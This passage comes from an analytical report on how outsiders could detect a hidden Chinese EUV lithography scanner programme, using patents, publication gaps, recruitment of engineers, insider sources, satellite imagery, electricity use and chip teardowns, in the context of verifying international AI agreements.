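If a group's total number of patent applications doubles every year, only 35 per cent of them will be past the usual 18-month delay before publication. A group that files steadily at Lin's rate of eight every 18 months would always have about eight applications that outsiders can't yet read. If the 18 months that Reuters examined ran up to its December 2025 report, Lin's group must have asked for early publication, which a secret programme would be unlikely to do.

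Patent counts are a poor measure of progress, partly because for many years Chinese local governments paid inventors to file. The AI Futures Project found only a few EUV patents from SMEE and doubts that EUV is a priority there. That may be right, but the count would also be low if SMEE had stopped filing openly. China's patent office can classify an application as secret, and it then publishes nothing unless the state lifts the secrecy. The United States does the same through secrecy orders.

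In CSET's history of EUV, VerWey counts the papers, people and money behind the technology from 1981 to 2017, then proposes thresholds for spotting the next new technology. One set requires more than 100 contributors from at least 25 institutions, 50 papers a year for five years, and over $100 million of investment. In EUV's case the money came first. Intel committed $200 million in 1992, when about 15 papers a year were appearing, and the number didn't pass 50 until 1998. ASML shipped its first production EUV system 15 years after that.

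VerWey's thresholds suit an open community that is inventing something. Applied unchanged, they would work badly for a searcher, because a Chinese team copying a known machine has much less to publish. VerWey also notes that comparatively few papers covered the light source, the hardest part to get right, perhaps because companies kept the work as a trade secret. Any group close to success could also publish little for the same reason.

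The investment test transfers better. Aishengna was founded with about a billion dollars in registered capital, ten times VerWey's threshold, so it met the test before there were any papers to count. The test works only when the recipient of the money is named. CSIS warns against reading too much into announcements such as a $43 billion investment in Chinese EUV lithography, because the state often spends heavily with little regard for efficiency.

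Job adverts are useful when they ask for an unusual skill. The Changchun Institute of Optics' call for lithography researchers, which Reuters found, is a clue to what the institute's coating and polishing machines were for. Pictures in adverts are much weaker evidence. Another user of the hobbyists' forum, tokenanalyst, noticed that SMEE's poster for recruiting 2026 graduates showed two machines, one larger than the company's known models. The larger machine could be the immersion scanner or an artist's idea of one.

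### When a subject goes quiet

Sometimes the best evidence of a secret program is that researchers stop publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no reply in American journals, and the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because the United States was building a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin in April. He was right, although Soviet spies had already reported on the British and American work.

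The inference was strong because fission was the most exciting subject in physics and many well-known people fell silent at once. One quiet group means much less. If a group publishes m papers a year on average, at random times, the chance of a year with none is

e^(−m)

A group that averages two papers a year has a 14 per cent chance of publishing none in a given year, so a searcher who follows fifty such groups should expect about seven to go quiet each year by chance. For a group that averages six papers, the chance is 1 in 400. The probability that four groups averaging two papers each all go quiet in the same year by chance alone is about 1 in 3,000, but a cut in shared funding would easily explain it.

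Papers can also become rarer because a whole field loses interest. VerWey found that EUV papers peaked around 1993 and again around 2006, and fell steeply after each peak as technical and economic obstacles mounted, although nobody had classified the subject. Comparing China with the rest of the world helps distinguish secrecy from lost interest, because disappointment with a technology should reduce papers everywhere, while Chinese secrecy should reduce only Chinese ones.

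The best way to check why papers have stopped is to trace the missing authors. Those who have changed subject appear on papers about something else, and those who have left research turn up at companies. Authors who keep their posts, take on students and publish nothing are the ones to ask about. An institute can try to hide the halt by publishing minor results, but this is hard because its best people have to spend time writing them.

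Chinese groups have so far kept publishing EUV research. Lin's group and the mask inspection team at the Shanghai synchrotron have both published since late 2024. Either these groups are separate from the secret programme, or the state is hiding only the work of combining the parts into a scanner. A searcher should therefore look first for gaps in the published research on how the parts work together, such as the alignment of a complete set of mirrors, and then for gaps in the research on light sources.

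### Using Chinese databases from abroad

Access has become harder since about 2022. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic work, cut many foreign subscribers off from dissertations and conference papers, which often contain more practical detail than journal articles. Company databases such as Tianyancha and Qichacha often refuse users without a mainland connection or telephone number. When the AI Futures Project prepared its June 2026 forecast, the entry on Yuliangsheng's founding was blocked. The official link to a journal article by leading Chinese chip executives didn't work either, so the group used a copy from another site. The article proposed the trial operation of a wholly Chinese 7-nanometre production line.

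Patents are the exception because China shares its patent data with other offices. Free services such as the European Patent Office's Espacenet carry Chinese applications with machine translations. Tender notices often reach foreign readers through aggregators such as BidsFactory or through the Chinese business press. These copies may omit the specification, which settled the SMEE rumour, so the searcher needs the original notice whenever a claim depends on the specification.

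Finding no record is much weaker evidence for a foreign searcher than for one in Shanghai, who can see the whole register. A search report should list the databases that refused access along with those that returned nothing. Asking someone in China to search could put that person at legal risk, because the counter-espionage law that Beijing revised in 2023 covers documents and data relating to national security, even if the person collecting them has no link to a spy agency. An international agreement could remove much of the difficulty by requiring each party to keep its company register, tender notices and patent files open to the other parties' inspectors.

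## Following people and using human and electronic intelligence

A country can learn to make its own scanner parts and keep the work out of public records, but it still needs people who know how to build a scanner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. That looks low if it includes everyone who can maintain a scanner, since Gilli and colleagues report that ASML alone has roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers in its customers' plants. But probably only a few thousand people have designed an EUV light source, its mirrors or the controls that synchronize the stages.

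Two people familiar with the Shenzhen prototype told Reuters that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former staff. Gilli and colleagues think hired engineers can help with subsystems but can't show a builder how to make the whole machine work. Some of the know-how is unwritten. For example, an ASML support engineer predicted a failure by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. The Shenzhen machine produced EUV light but no working chips, which fits both accounts. If no one person knows enough, a builder has to recruit a group of people with different skills, which is easier to notice than a single hire.

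Engineers' movements are a weaker sign of immersion scanners. SMEE has employed scanner engineers since 2002, and Aishengna reportedly took its teams from two Chinese companies, so no engineers had to cross a border.

### How the Shenzhen project recruited

China began an aggressive drive in 2019 to hire chip specialists working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus home-buying subsidies, according to policy documents that Reuters reviewed. Two ASML employees of Chinese nationality in the Netherlands said that Huawei recruiters had approached them since at least 2020. Those approaches began about five years before the team finished the prototype and are among the earliest signs in the record, but they were ambiguous because Huawei also hires engineers for phones, networks and chip design.

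Recruiters mainly targeted recently retired engineers and scientists born in China, who knew sensitive technology but faced fewer professional constraints after leaving ASML. One veteran received an identity card in a false name with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues, whom he also had to call by their aliases. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the staff were building, or even that they were there.

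Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another. Their members often sleep on site and can't go home during the working week, and the company restricts phones for the more sensitive teams.

Other recruitment was public. In March 2025, the Changchun Institute of Optics put out a call for lithography researchers, offering "uncapped" salaries, research grants of up to 4 million yuan and another 1 million in personal subsidies.

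The people to follow include more than retired ASML staff. The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, wrote in its April 2026 annual report that China attracts Western researchers and sends its own students and researchers to the West to gain knowledge they can use at home. According to The Decoder's *China actively targeting Taiwan's chip talent and technology, security report says*, Taiwan's National Security Bureau found that China uses indirect channels to recruit chip specialists in Taiwan. A departing engineer may therefore name a new employer that has no visible link to lithography scanners.

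### What a watcher can see

False names hide recruits at their new workplace, but their former colleagues still notice that they have left. Counting departures is therefore easier than looking for the recruits where they now work.

Some departures will bunch together by chance. Suppose each member of a group of 40 specialists has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. Two will leave in an average year, and the chance that six or more leave is about 1.4 per cent. A searcher who follows 30 such groups should expect a cluster that large every two or three years, even if there is no secret project.

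The mix of specialities among the people who leave is more informative than their number. The table gives rough judgements of what a group of departures would suggest if the people went to China or stopped saying where they work.

| Speciality | Who else hires these people | What a cluster would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light sources | Makers of mask inspection tools, laser laboratories | EUV work of some kind |
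| Mirror polishing, coating and measurement | Telescope and satellite builders, synchrotrons | Someone is trying to make very precise optics |
| Wafer stages and their controls | Makers of other chip tools and precision machines | A scanner or an inspection machine |
| Integration of the whole scanner | Very few employers | Someone is assembling a complete scanner |
| Customer support | Chip plants, other toolmakers | Someone is running scanners, or expects to |

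If only light-source experts left, they might be building an inspection tool. If people from the first four rows left within two or three years of one another, a scanner would be by far the most likely explanation. Support engineers would probably follow later, because a builder has little work for them until a machine runs every day.

Outsiders can make a rough count from professional profiles. A deleted profile is weak evidence by itself, because retired people stop updating theirs and LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023. Several deletions among members of one former team are worth following up, especially if some of them later appear on patents. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, files patents openly in Shanghai, so false names are evidently not used everywhere.

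Travel records might show an engineer making repeated short trips to one Chinese city before retiring there. But two people told Reuters that China had given passports to some naturalised citizens of other countries and let them hold dual nationality, which Chinese law prohibits. A person who enters on a Chinese passport needs no visa, so a search of visa applications would miss the trip, though airline records would still show the flight.

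### Who may do the watching

ASML is best placed to notice when employees leave, but European privacy law limits how far it can track them afterward. The company told Reuters that it cannot restrict where former employees work, but that they are still bound by confidentiality clauses. Those clauses have proved difficult to enforce across borders. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment over trade secrets that a former engineer was accused of stealing. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents. Even if a judgment can't be collected, it can give investigators names, dates and a description of what was taken.

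ASML also limits EUV knowledge to selected employees, so its access list shows whose departures matter most. The company could give a government yearly totals of these departures by speciality without naming anyone.

Intelligence services can do more than an employer. The Netherlands widened its espionage law on 15 May 2025, according to its civilian intelligence service (AIVD, 2026). It is now a crime to leak sensitive information that is not a state secret, or to act for a foreign government, if this could seriously harm Dutch interests. But changing jobs is not a crime, so prosecutors would have to show what an engineer passed on in Shenzhen, and the evidence would be inside the compound.

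Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports that a prominent China watcher called the prototype a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That may be too harsh, because it isn't clear how they could lawfully have stopped retired engineers from leaving.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence told Reuters that the Netherlands was developing policies that would require "knowledge institutions" to screen staff, so that people with bad intentions or at risk of pressure don't get access to sensitive technology. The standard Dutch certificate of conduct does not cover an applicant's behaviour or connections outside the EU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference, government-funded study warns*. Screening people when they are hired would not catch someone who accepts an offer twenty years later, but it would at least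 record who had access to what.

The Dutch services' public warnings are too general to identify a project. *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025*, a Dutch government threat assessment, describes the danger of Chinese espionage as undiminished. In May 2025 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said China was stepping up espionage on Dutch chip technology, according to DutchNews.nl (2025).

In its 2026 report, the AIVD says the Chinese threat has "broadened and deepened", according to Cursor's *AIVD continues to warn against knowledge theft*. The Chinese embassy called the report inaccurate and baseless, and said Chinese research partnerships were lawful and mutually beneficial, according to MLex's *China slams Dutch security report as baseless, rejects espionage claims* (2026). Most such partnerships surely are lawful. Much of the recruitment for Shenzhen probably was too, so a search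 limited to crimes would miss it.

### Suspicion by ethnicity

Watching people can easily turn into suspecting everyone of Chinese origin. The United States had this problem with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants, of whom 88 per cent were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

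The harm went well beyond the defendants. In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese origin in the United States. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. They also found from affiliations on scientific papers that more scientists of Chinese origin were moving back to China, so a policy meant to protect knowledge may have helped Chinese recruiters.

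Suspecting engineers because of their ethnicity is also a poor way to find a scanner. Suppose 2,000 engineers of Chinese origin work in a country's chip industry and a secret project hires 40 of them. Treating all 2,000 as suspects would be a mistake for 98 per cent of them, and it would miss every recruit of another origin. It would also give the best witnesses good reason to keep quiet about an offer. Recruiters approach Chinese engineers first, and the two ASML employees who described Huawei's approaches are Chinese nationals.

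The main response is to base monitoring on people's roles and know-how rather than their nationality. Dutch law already prohibits screening that targets only Chinese nationals. *Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026), a study funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, treats the recruitment of people with advanced knowledge as one of China's main methods of acquiring technology. According to Tom's Hardware, the study proposes deeper checks for staff with direct access to a company's most valuable technology, including whether they could be bribed or blackmailed, and lighter checks for junior staff and contractors.

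Investigators would therefore ask everyone on an EUV access list the same questions when they leave, whatever their nationality. Chinese-born engineers would probably still attract more follow-up, because the project prefers them and more of them move to China. But investigators would need a reason connected with the engineer's work to follow up, such as a move to a lithography employer.

### What insiders can reveal

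Insiders can say what a machine is for and whether it works, which purchase records and patents seldom show. The table compares the kinds of human and electronic sources.

| Source | What it can establish | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on one team | What the team makes, its test results, who works there | Whether the complete scanner prints wafers |
| Manager or integration engineer | The purpose, schedule and performance of the machine | Little, but few such people exist and security staff watch them closely |
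| Supplier's employee | Specifications, quantities and delivery addresses | What the customer does with the parts |
| Defector | The same as the engineer or manager, under long questioning | Anything after the defector left |
| Intercepted messages | Contacts, places, dates and orders | Work that people discuss only in person |
| Copied computer files | Drawings, test logs and parts lists | Whether a design became a working machine |

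Whistleblower programmes try to bring such people forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 after three people exposed its misuse of customers' money, and their awards came to $83 million. A reward for exposing a scanner would have to compete with signing bonuses that can reach $700,000 or more, which governments could afford.

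Keeping whistleblowers safe is harder. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum for them and reporting channels that withstand heavy state surveillance. An engineer who lives in a guarded compound may have no private access to a phone, and one who flees may leave relatives behind. China also publicises the risk. In April 2026 its Ministry of State Security released several cases that included insider leaks of chip technology, according to Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026).

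Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers because countries would probably sign a treaty like theirs only if fear of AI were widespread. They want leaders to present reporting violations as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. This may work less well on scanner engineers than on staff at AI laboratories, since an engineer who polishes mirrors is further from the dangers of AI and may think it patriotic to end China's dependence on foreign machines.

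Interviews can reach people who would not come forward on their own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, but with officials of the inspected state present. Scher and Thiergart ask for interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. These would produce franker answers, but governments would be slower to accept them. Polygraphs are no substitute, because scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

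To find an undeclared laboratory, inspectors can start by asking staff at declared organisations, such as SMEE and the optics institutes, where former colleagues went. If six people from one stage-control group left for an employer that nobody can name, that is a lead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends regular meetings in person, so that a state can't silence people simply by blocking their messages. It also recommends limiting questions to an agreed scope to protect trade secrets.

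The 2026 proposal also suggests false-flag recruitment, in which investigators pose as a covert project to see who would join. To detect a scanner project, an intelligence service could instead have a cooperating engineer reply to a real recruiter. The service would learn from the recruiter's questions which skills the project lacks, without tempting anyone into an offence.

### Intercepts and computer intrusions

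Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, can work without a source inside the project. The AIVD reports that in 2025 foreign states obtained messages of politicians, officials and critics abroad, partly by breaking into telecom companies outside the Netherlands. It adds that such data can sometimes reveal where a person is. An intelligence service looking for a scanner could use the same kind of access to check whether engineers from several institutes regularly visit one site.

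Restricting phones protects conversations inside the laboratory, but suppliers, recruiters and families still have to communicate. An intercepted delivery address or complaint about a late mirror may be more useful than a manager's phone call. Phones that go silent near one compound every Monday and reconnect every Friday would also be a clue, though many military sites would produce the same pattern.

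Access to a project's computers could reveal far more. A log of overlay measurements would show how well a scanner works, and a parts list would show which foreign suppliers to question. Analysts would still need to check that the files describe a real machine, because engineers also simulate machines they never build. The MIVD judges that China is now probably level with the United States in offensive cyber operations, so China presumably protects its own secret laboratories well.

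Thefts from Western companies are easier to study than files in Shenzhen. In 2023 ASML said that a former employee in China had taken data about its lithography tools from an internal product database, one of several insider thefts since 2015, according to Tom's Hardware. If thieves keep looking for files on one subsystem, the builder probably still has trouble with it. ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf could share records of what intruders searched for, as they could with refused enquiries. These records would have gaps, since the Dutch detect only a limited part of China's cyber operations against their interests, according to an MIVD estimate.

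Intelligence is also difficult to use in a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that national intelligence is harder for third parties to verify, although the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national services. A government that shows its evidence may expose the source. When American officials claimed in 2026 that an ASML EUV scanner had reached China, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were withholding evidence to protect a source or had no good evidence.

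### How compartmented work weakens a single source

How hard it is to keep a project with thousands of staff secret depends on how many of them know its purpose. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling an outsider in any year, independently of the others.

| People who know the purpose | Chance that someone tells within a year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
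| 30 | 3% | 14% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost certain |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but the table shows why managers isolate teams. According to Reuters, few people inside Huawei know the scope of its chip work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar point about violations involving only a small, well-vetted and closely watched group. It also warns that automation could reduce the number of people who might talk about an AI project. AI may likewise reduce the number who work on a scanner's software and calculations, but for now people still have to polish mirrors, align them and repair the machine.

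The builder cannot fully isolate its teams, because the light source, optics and stages disturb one another and some engineers must know about several of them. These engineers are the most valuable people for an intelligence service to reach. False names also work poorly among specialists who have spent their careers together, as the ASML veteran found on arriving in Shenzhen.

A single source on a team can easily mislead without lying. Someone who sees EUV light every day may believe the scanner is nearly finished, while a colleague who measures the wafers knows the image is blurred. An engineer who uses an alias inside the laboratory and a real name outside can also make one team look like two.

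Some sources lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The claim depended heavily on one Iraqi defector in Germany, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. A searcher should ask each insider for physical details that somebody else can check, such as the number of mirrors, the maker of the laser or the date of the first exposed wafer. Two accounts from separate teams are much stronger evidence than two from people who talk to each other regularly.

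## Looking for the buildings and their power use

Engineers need a building to work on a scanner, and satellites can photograph that building for years. How much images or electricity records can help depends on what the site is for. It may be a laboratory where engineers develop one subsystem, such as the light source or the mirrors, a hall where they assemble and test complete scanners, or a plant where manufacturers use the scanners to make chips.

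### What each site needs

| Need | Subsystem laboratory | Assembly hall | Chip plant | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | A few rooms | One large hall | Whole floors | Large air-handling units on the roof |
| A floor that hardly vibrates | A separate concrete block under the instrument | A thick slab | A thick slab on closely spaced columns | The foundations, until the roof goes on |
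| Height and cranes | Seldom | A tall bay with overhead cranes | Several storeys, with pumps and lasers below the scanners | The height of the building, but not the cranes |
| Hydrogen | For EUV light sources | For testing EUV scanners | All the time | Storage tanks and delivery trailers |
| Cooling water | Little | Enough for the machines on test | A great deal | Cooling towers, at a large site |
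| Vacuum | For most EUV work | For EUV scanners | For many machines | Nothing |

A subsystem laboratory is almost impossible to recognise from above. A group that polishes mirrors needs quiet rooms at a steady temperature, but so does any university physics department. The best clue to work on EUV sources is hydrogen, which keeps tin off the collector mirror. A source using 400 litres a minute around the clock would need about 50 kilograms a day, or one trailer of gas roughly every six days. An optics institute has few other uses for that much. Chip plants also use hydrogen, so the clue works only at sites that make no chips. It doesn't help detect work on immersion scanners, which don't need hydrogen.

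An assembly hall is taller than a laboratory, but many factories have tall bays. The hall also doesn't have to be near the places that make the parts. ASML's *TCFD Report* shows that the company's largest manufacturing sites are spread across seven places, including Veldhoven, Berlin, San Diego and Tainan. Deliveries would hardly stand out either. If a builder shipped a dozen EUV scanners a year and used 20 trucks for each, as ASML does, it would send out 240 trucks a year, fewer than one a day.

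A chip plant is easy to find because it has long windowless halls, cooling towers, gas tanks, water treatment and its own substation. But a picture of the roof doesn't show which scanners are inside. According to Tom's Hardware, the first Aishengna machines are due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, all of which already have plants running, so satellite images would not show their arrival.

### How much power a scanner draws

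ASML (2025) reports the measured power use of its own machines. The NXE:3800E, its current main EUV model, uses 1.26 megawatts, and the EXE:5000A, which has wider mirrors to print finer lines, uses 1.37. The NXT:2150, a recent immersion scanner, uses 0.17. These figures include the laser, the pumps, the treatment of waste gas, and the energy needed to supply cooling and gas, so they are close to what one more scanner adds to a site's consumption.

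Other estimates are similar. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) cites the research firm TechInsights, which estimates that an EUV scanner uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 1.16 megawatts. Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, says EUV machines use about ten times as much power as immersion scanners. For ASML's newer models, the ratio is about seven.

A whole advanced plant uses far more power. CSIS's *Energy Considerations at the Dawn of Strategic Manufacturing* puts the first phase of TSMC's Arizona plant at roughly 200 megawatts and says the planned expansion could take the plant past 1,000. The table compares the Arizona plant with two made-up sites, a smaller chip plant that uses 50 megawatts and a research institute that uses 3.

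| Extra scanner | Power | Increase at a 200-megawatt plant | Increase at a 50-megawatt plant | Increase at a 3-megawatt institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 0.17 megawatts | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| EUV | 1.26 megawatts | 0.6% | 2.5% | 42% |
| EUV with wider mirrors | 1.37 megawatts | 0.7% | 2.7% | 46% |

A 1 per cent change in the Arizona plant's power use is 2 megawatts, more than any of these scanners draws, and hot weather could easily cause it. Ten extra immersion scanners would still add less than 1 per cent. Van Gerven reports that EUV accounts for about a tenth of a plant's electricity, which in a 200-megawatt plant would power about 16 EUV scanners. Even an inspector who knew the plant's exact total consumption couldn't tell from it whether the plant had 16 EUV scanners or 17.

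Small production runs need little energy. Each pass of a wafer through the NXE:3800E takes 5.5 kilowatt-hours, so a thousand wafers with 20 EUV layers each take 110 megawatt-hours. That is enough wafers for ten thousand large AI chips, even with many failures. If EUV is a tenth of the total, the whole process takes about 1,100 megawatt-hours, which the Arizona plant's first phase would use in five and a half hours. A small, inexperienced plant would use several times as much per wafer because its clean-air fans run whether or not there are wafers to process. Even so, inspectors couldn't rule out such a run from a country's electricity statistics.

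Assembling scanners doesn't take much power either. ASML's sites used 639,585 megawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 73 megawatts, and ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 535 systems sold that year. That comes to about 1,200 megawatt-hours per system, including all of ASML's offices and research but not suppliers such as Zeiss. At that rate, building the 20 immersion scanners planned for 2027 would take an average of 2.7 megawatts over the year.

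EUV scanners are also becoming more efficient. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the energy per wafer pass as 5.9 kilowatt-hours in 2024 and 5.5 in 2025, down from 12.8 for the model ASML measured in 2018. Most of that gain came from exposing more wafers an hour, which doesn't lower the power a searcher would see. A new laser could lower it, and Van Gerven describes an American project to test one that might make the light source ten times as efficient. If the source now takes 1 of the scanner's 1.26 megawatts, the scanner would then draw 0.36 megawatts, about twice as much as an immersion scanner.

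### When electricity records can help

As the last column of the table shows, an EUV scanner would raise the consumption of a small institute or a warehouse by a large fraction, and the site might need a new transformer or a bigger grid connection before the machine could run. The utility often has applications for these on file months in advance. Investigators can therefore use power records to flag a site that has no obvious need for an extra megawatt, but they can't tell from the records what the megawatt is for.

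The most likely innocent explanation today is computers. By the rule of thumb that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 1.26 megawatts would run about 1,260 H100 chips with their cooling, and many research institutes are buying AI servers. The pattern of power use over time may help distinguish a scanner from computers. A busy computing cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, while a scanner on test starts and stops as engineers adjust it. But a scanner in regular production runs steadily, so its power use looks much more like a cluster's. Hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges also use around a megawatt all day.

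Outsiders seldom have electricity records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could get grid data through espionage or by placing measuring devices on the grid, and note that economists have used energy consumption to question China's reported growth. Finding a single site requires data on one customer's use, which is much harder to obtain than national totals. A site that generates its own power wouldn't appear in the utility's records, although a generating plant beside an optics laboratory would itself be unusual.

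### What satellites have found at data centres

Researchers have had more practice looking for data centres. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four is a small sample, and they caution that their 10-megawatt detection limit rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

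Cooling explains much of the difference. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and at 10 megawatts the cheapest way to remove it is usually a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks strange. At 1 megawatt, air-cooled chillers are enough, and these are long boxes like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

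A scanner also turns almost all its power into heat, so this part of the finding applies to scanner halls. A hall with one EUV machine on test would release between one and a few megawatts of heat, about the same as the data centres that the classifier missed. Reaching 10 megawatts would take eight EUV scanners or about 60 immersion scanners running at once. An agreement should have caught a builder well before it had that many machines on test.

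The shape of the building is less help. A data centre stands out because it produces so much heat for its floor area, while a scanner hall needs a lot of floor for its clean rooms and looks like any other precision factory. There are also fewer examples to learn from, since a program can be trained on images of hundreds of known data centres, but the only known assembly sites for advanced scanners are ASML's halls and a handful of others.

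Missing a scanner hall is also much more serious than missing a data centre of the same power. A 1.26-megawatt data centre holds about 1,260 H100s. An NXE:3800E running half the hours in a year could expose about 50,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each, enough for three million H100-sized chips before defects. A crude Chinese machine might manage a tenth of that or less, but missing it would still be far more serious than missing the data centre, provided the rest of the plant could keep up.

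Thermal satellite images add little to the search for these buildings. SatVu (2025), a British company, published one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which the cooling systems and substations are visible. Each pixel covers 3.5 metres, and the site is one of the largest of its kind in the United States. The chiller for a single EUV scanner would fill only two or three pixels and look like a supermarket's. An image would be most useful if taken on a cold night, when an office or a warehouse has no reason to run a chiller. Such images haven't always been available. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the camera that took the Rockdale image had already failed, and SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image.

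According to its *Methodology*, the American research group Epoch AI finds data centres through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, then measures each site with the help of building permits and company disclosures. The group told 404 Media that some sites are too obscure for anyone to have mentioned them. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the data centres Epoch had catalogued held only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, though Epoch was looking only for large sites.

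### Pictures of Chinese sites

The Shenzhen prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, so it should be one of the easier machines to find. But Shenzhen has thousands of factory floors, roofs hide what is on them, and the Reuters account of the machine gives no address.

The housing and security around a secret project may be easier to see than the scanner. Staff who sleep on site need beds, kitchens and somewhere to exercise, and a high-security laboratory needs fences and guarded gates. An ordinary equipment factory has little reason to combine all of these with clean-room air handling and gas tanks. A weapons laboratory might, so finding this combination would narrow the search but not confirm that a site is building lithography machines.

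In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip sites that had gone up quickly since 2022 in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. People familiar with the sites told the newspaper that Huawei ran one as a production line for advanced chips, and that the other two belonged to SwaySure, a memory maker, and SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company. The images showed where the buildings were and how fast they went up, but the newspaper relied on its sources to learn what they were for. SemiAnalysis had a clearer result in 2024, when it pointed to an enclosed bridge between two neighbouring SMIC buildings, only one of which was under American restrictions. The bridge suggested that wafers were moving between them.

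Both cases began with a known company. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, found new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, a site already known for China's nuclear tests. The AI Futures Project lists underused open data as one of the open questions in its forecast, and old satellite images are a good candidate for such data.

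A searcher could start with the address that Aishengna shares with Yuliangsheng, then add the addresses of their suppliers and any site named in a tender or a job advert. Commercial image archives go back years, so the searcher can look at each place before and after the company arrived. Pictures from the months when the site was open ground may show whether the builders poured an unusually thick floor. Later pictures may show new chillers, a gas tank or a power line. None of this would identify a scanner, but the searcher could rule out a registered address that turned out to be a car park or a block of flats.

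Ground sensors can detect vibration from pumps and compressors, even in underground rooms. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, because someone has to place them near the site.

### Light from a particle accelerator

Accelerator-based sources are the exception, because they may need a building of their own. The best-known Chinese design comes from Tsinghua University and is called steady-state microbunching. Electrons travel around a ring, and a laser gathers them into bunches shorter than the wavelength of EUV light. The electrons in a bunch radiate in step, so their waves add up to far stronger light than the same electrons would emit out of step. The bunches hold together lap after lap, which makes the light nearly continuous.

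According to Tom's Hardware, the ring would have to be 100 to 150 metres around, or 32 to 48 metres across. That is far larger than a scanner, but it would fit inside an ordinary industrial building, and a satellite image might show only a plain roof. Construction would reveal more, because the ring needs thick concrete walls to stop radiation.

According to the AI Futures Project, Tsinghua's group has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, a new city south-west of Beijing, but this is still some way from a working source. Tom's Hardware wrote after the July 2026 news about Aishengna that the concept "remains an academic project".

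In September 2023 a false rumour spread on Chinese social media that a huge EUV factory built around such a ring was going up in Xiongan. The firm that designed the building in the accompanying picture soon pointed out that it was the High Energy Photon Source, a research synchrotron near Beijing. Anyone who knew the dimensions could have caught the mistake, because that synchrotron has a circumference of about 1,360 metres, roughly ten times that of the ring Tsinghua needs.

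Research synchrotrons have many innocent users, so an accelerator is more suspicious if it stands next to a chip plant. The American company xLight plans to pipe light from a large accelerator to ASML scanners inside the plant. The accelerator has to be close to the scanners because the pipe must hold a vacuum and every extra mirror wastes light. A long shielded building joined to a chip plant would be a good reason to ask questions, and it might be visible from orbit, unlike an additional scanner inside the plant.

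This sign may not last. Bits&Chips names xLight, Substrate and Tau Systems as companies pursuing other kinds of EUV source. Tau Systems works on accelerators that use lasers to do in centimetres what ordinary ones do over many metres. The Swiss design for mask inspection is already small enough for a chip plant, although checking masks takes much less light than exposing wafers. A source strong enough for production could go inside the plant if it shrank to that size.

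## Working out from a finished chip which lithography made it

Chips made with a scanner that outsiders can't see may still end up in phones that anyone can buy. Specialist laboratories take such chips apart, mostly for companies that want to study a competitor's product or check whether it uses their patents. These teardowns have also produced much of the public evidence about what SMIC can make.

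### How a teardown works

The analyst first removes the package with chemicals or by grinding to reach the die, the piece of silicon inside. A photograph of the die shows its size and where the processors and memory are. Comparing it with a photograph of the previous model's die shows how much each block has shrunk, but these photographs are too coarse to show single wires.

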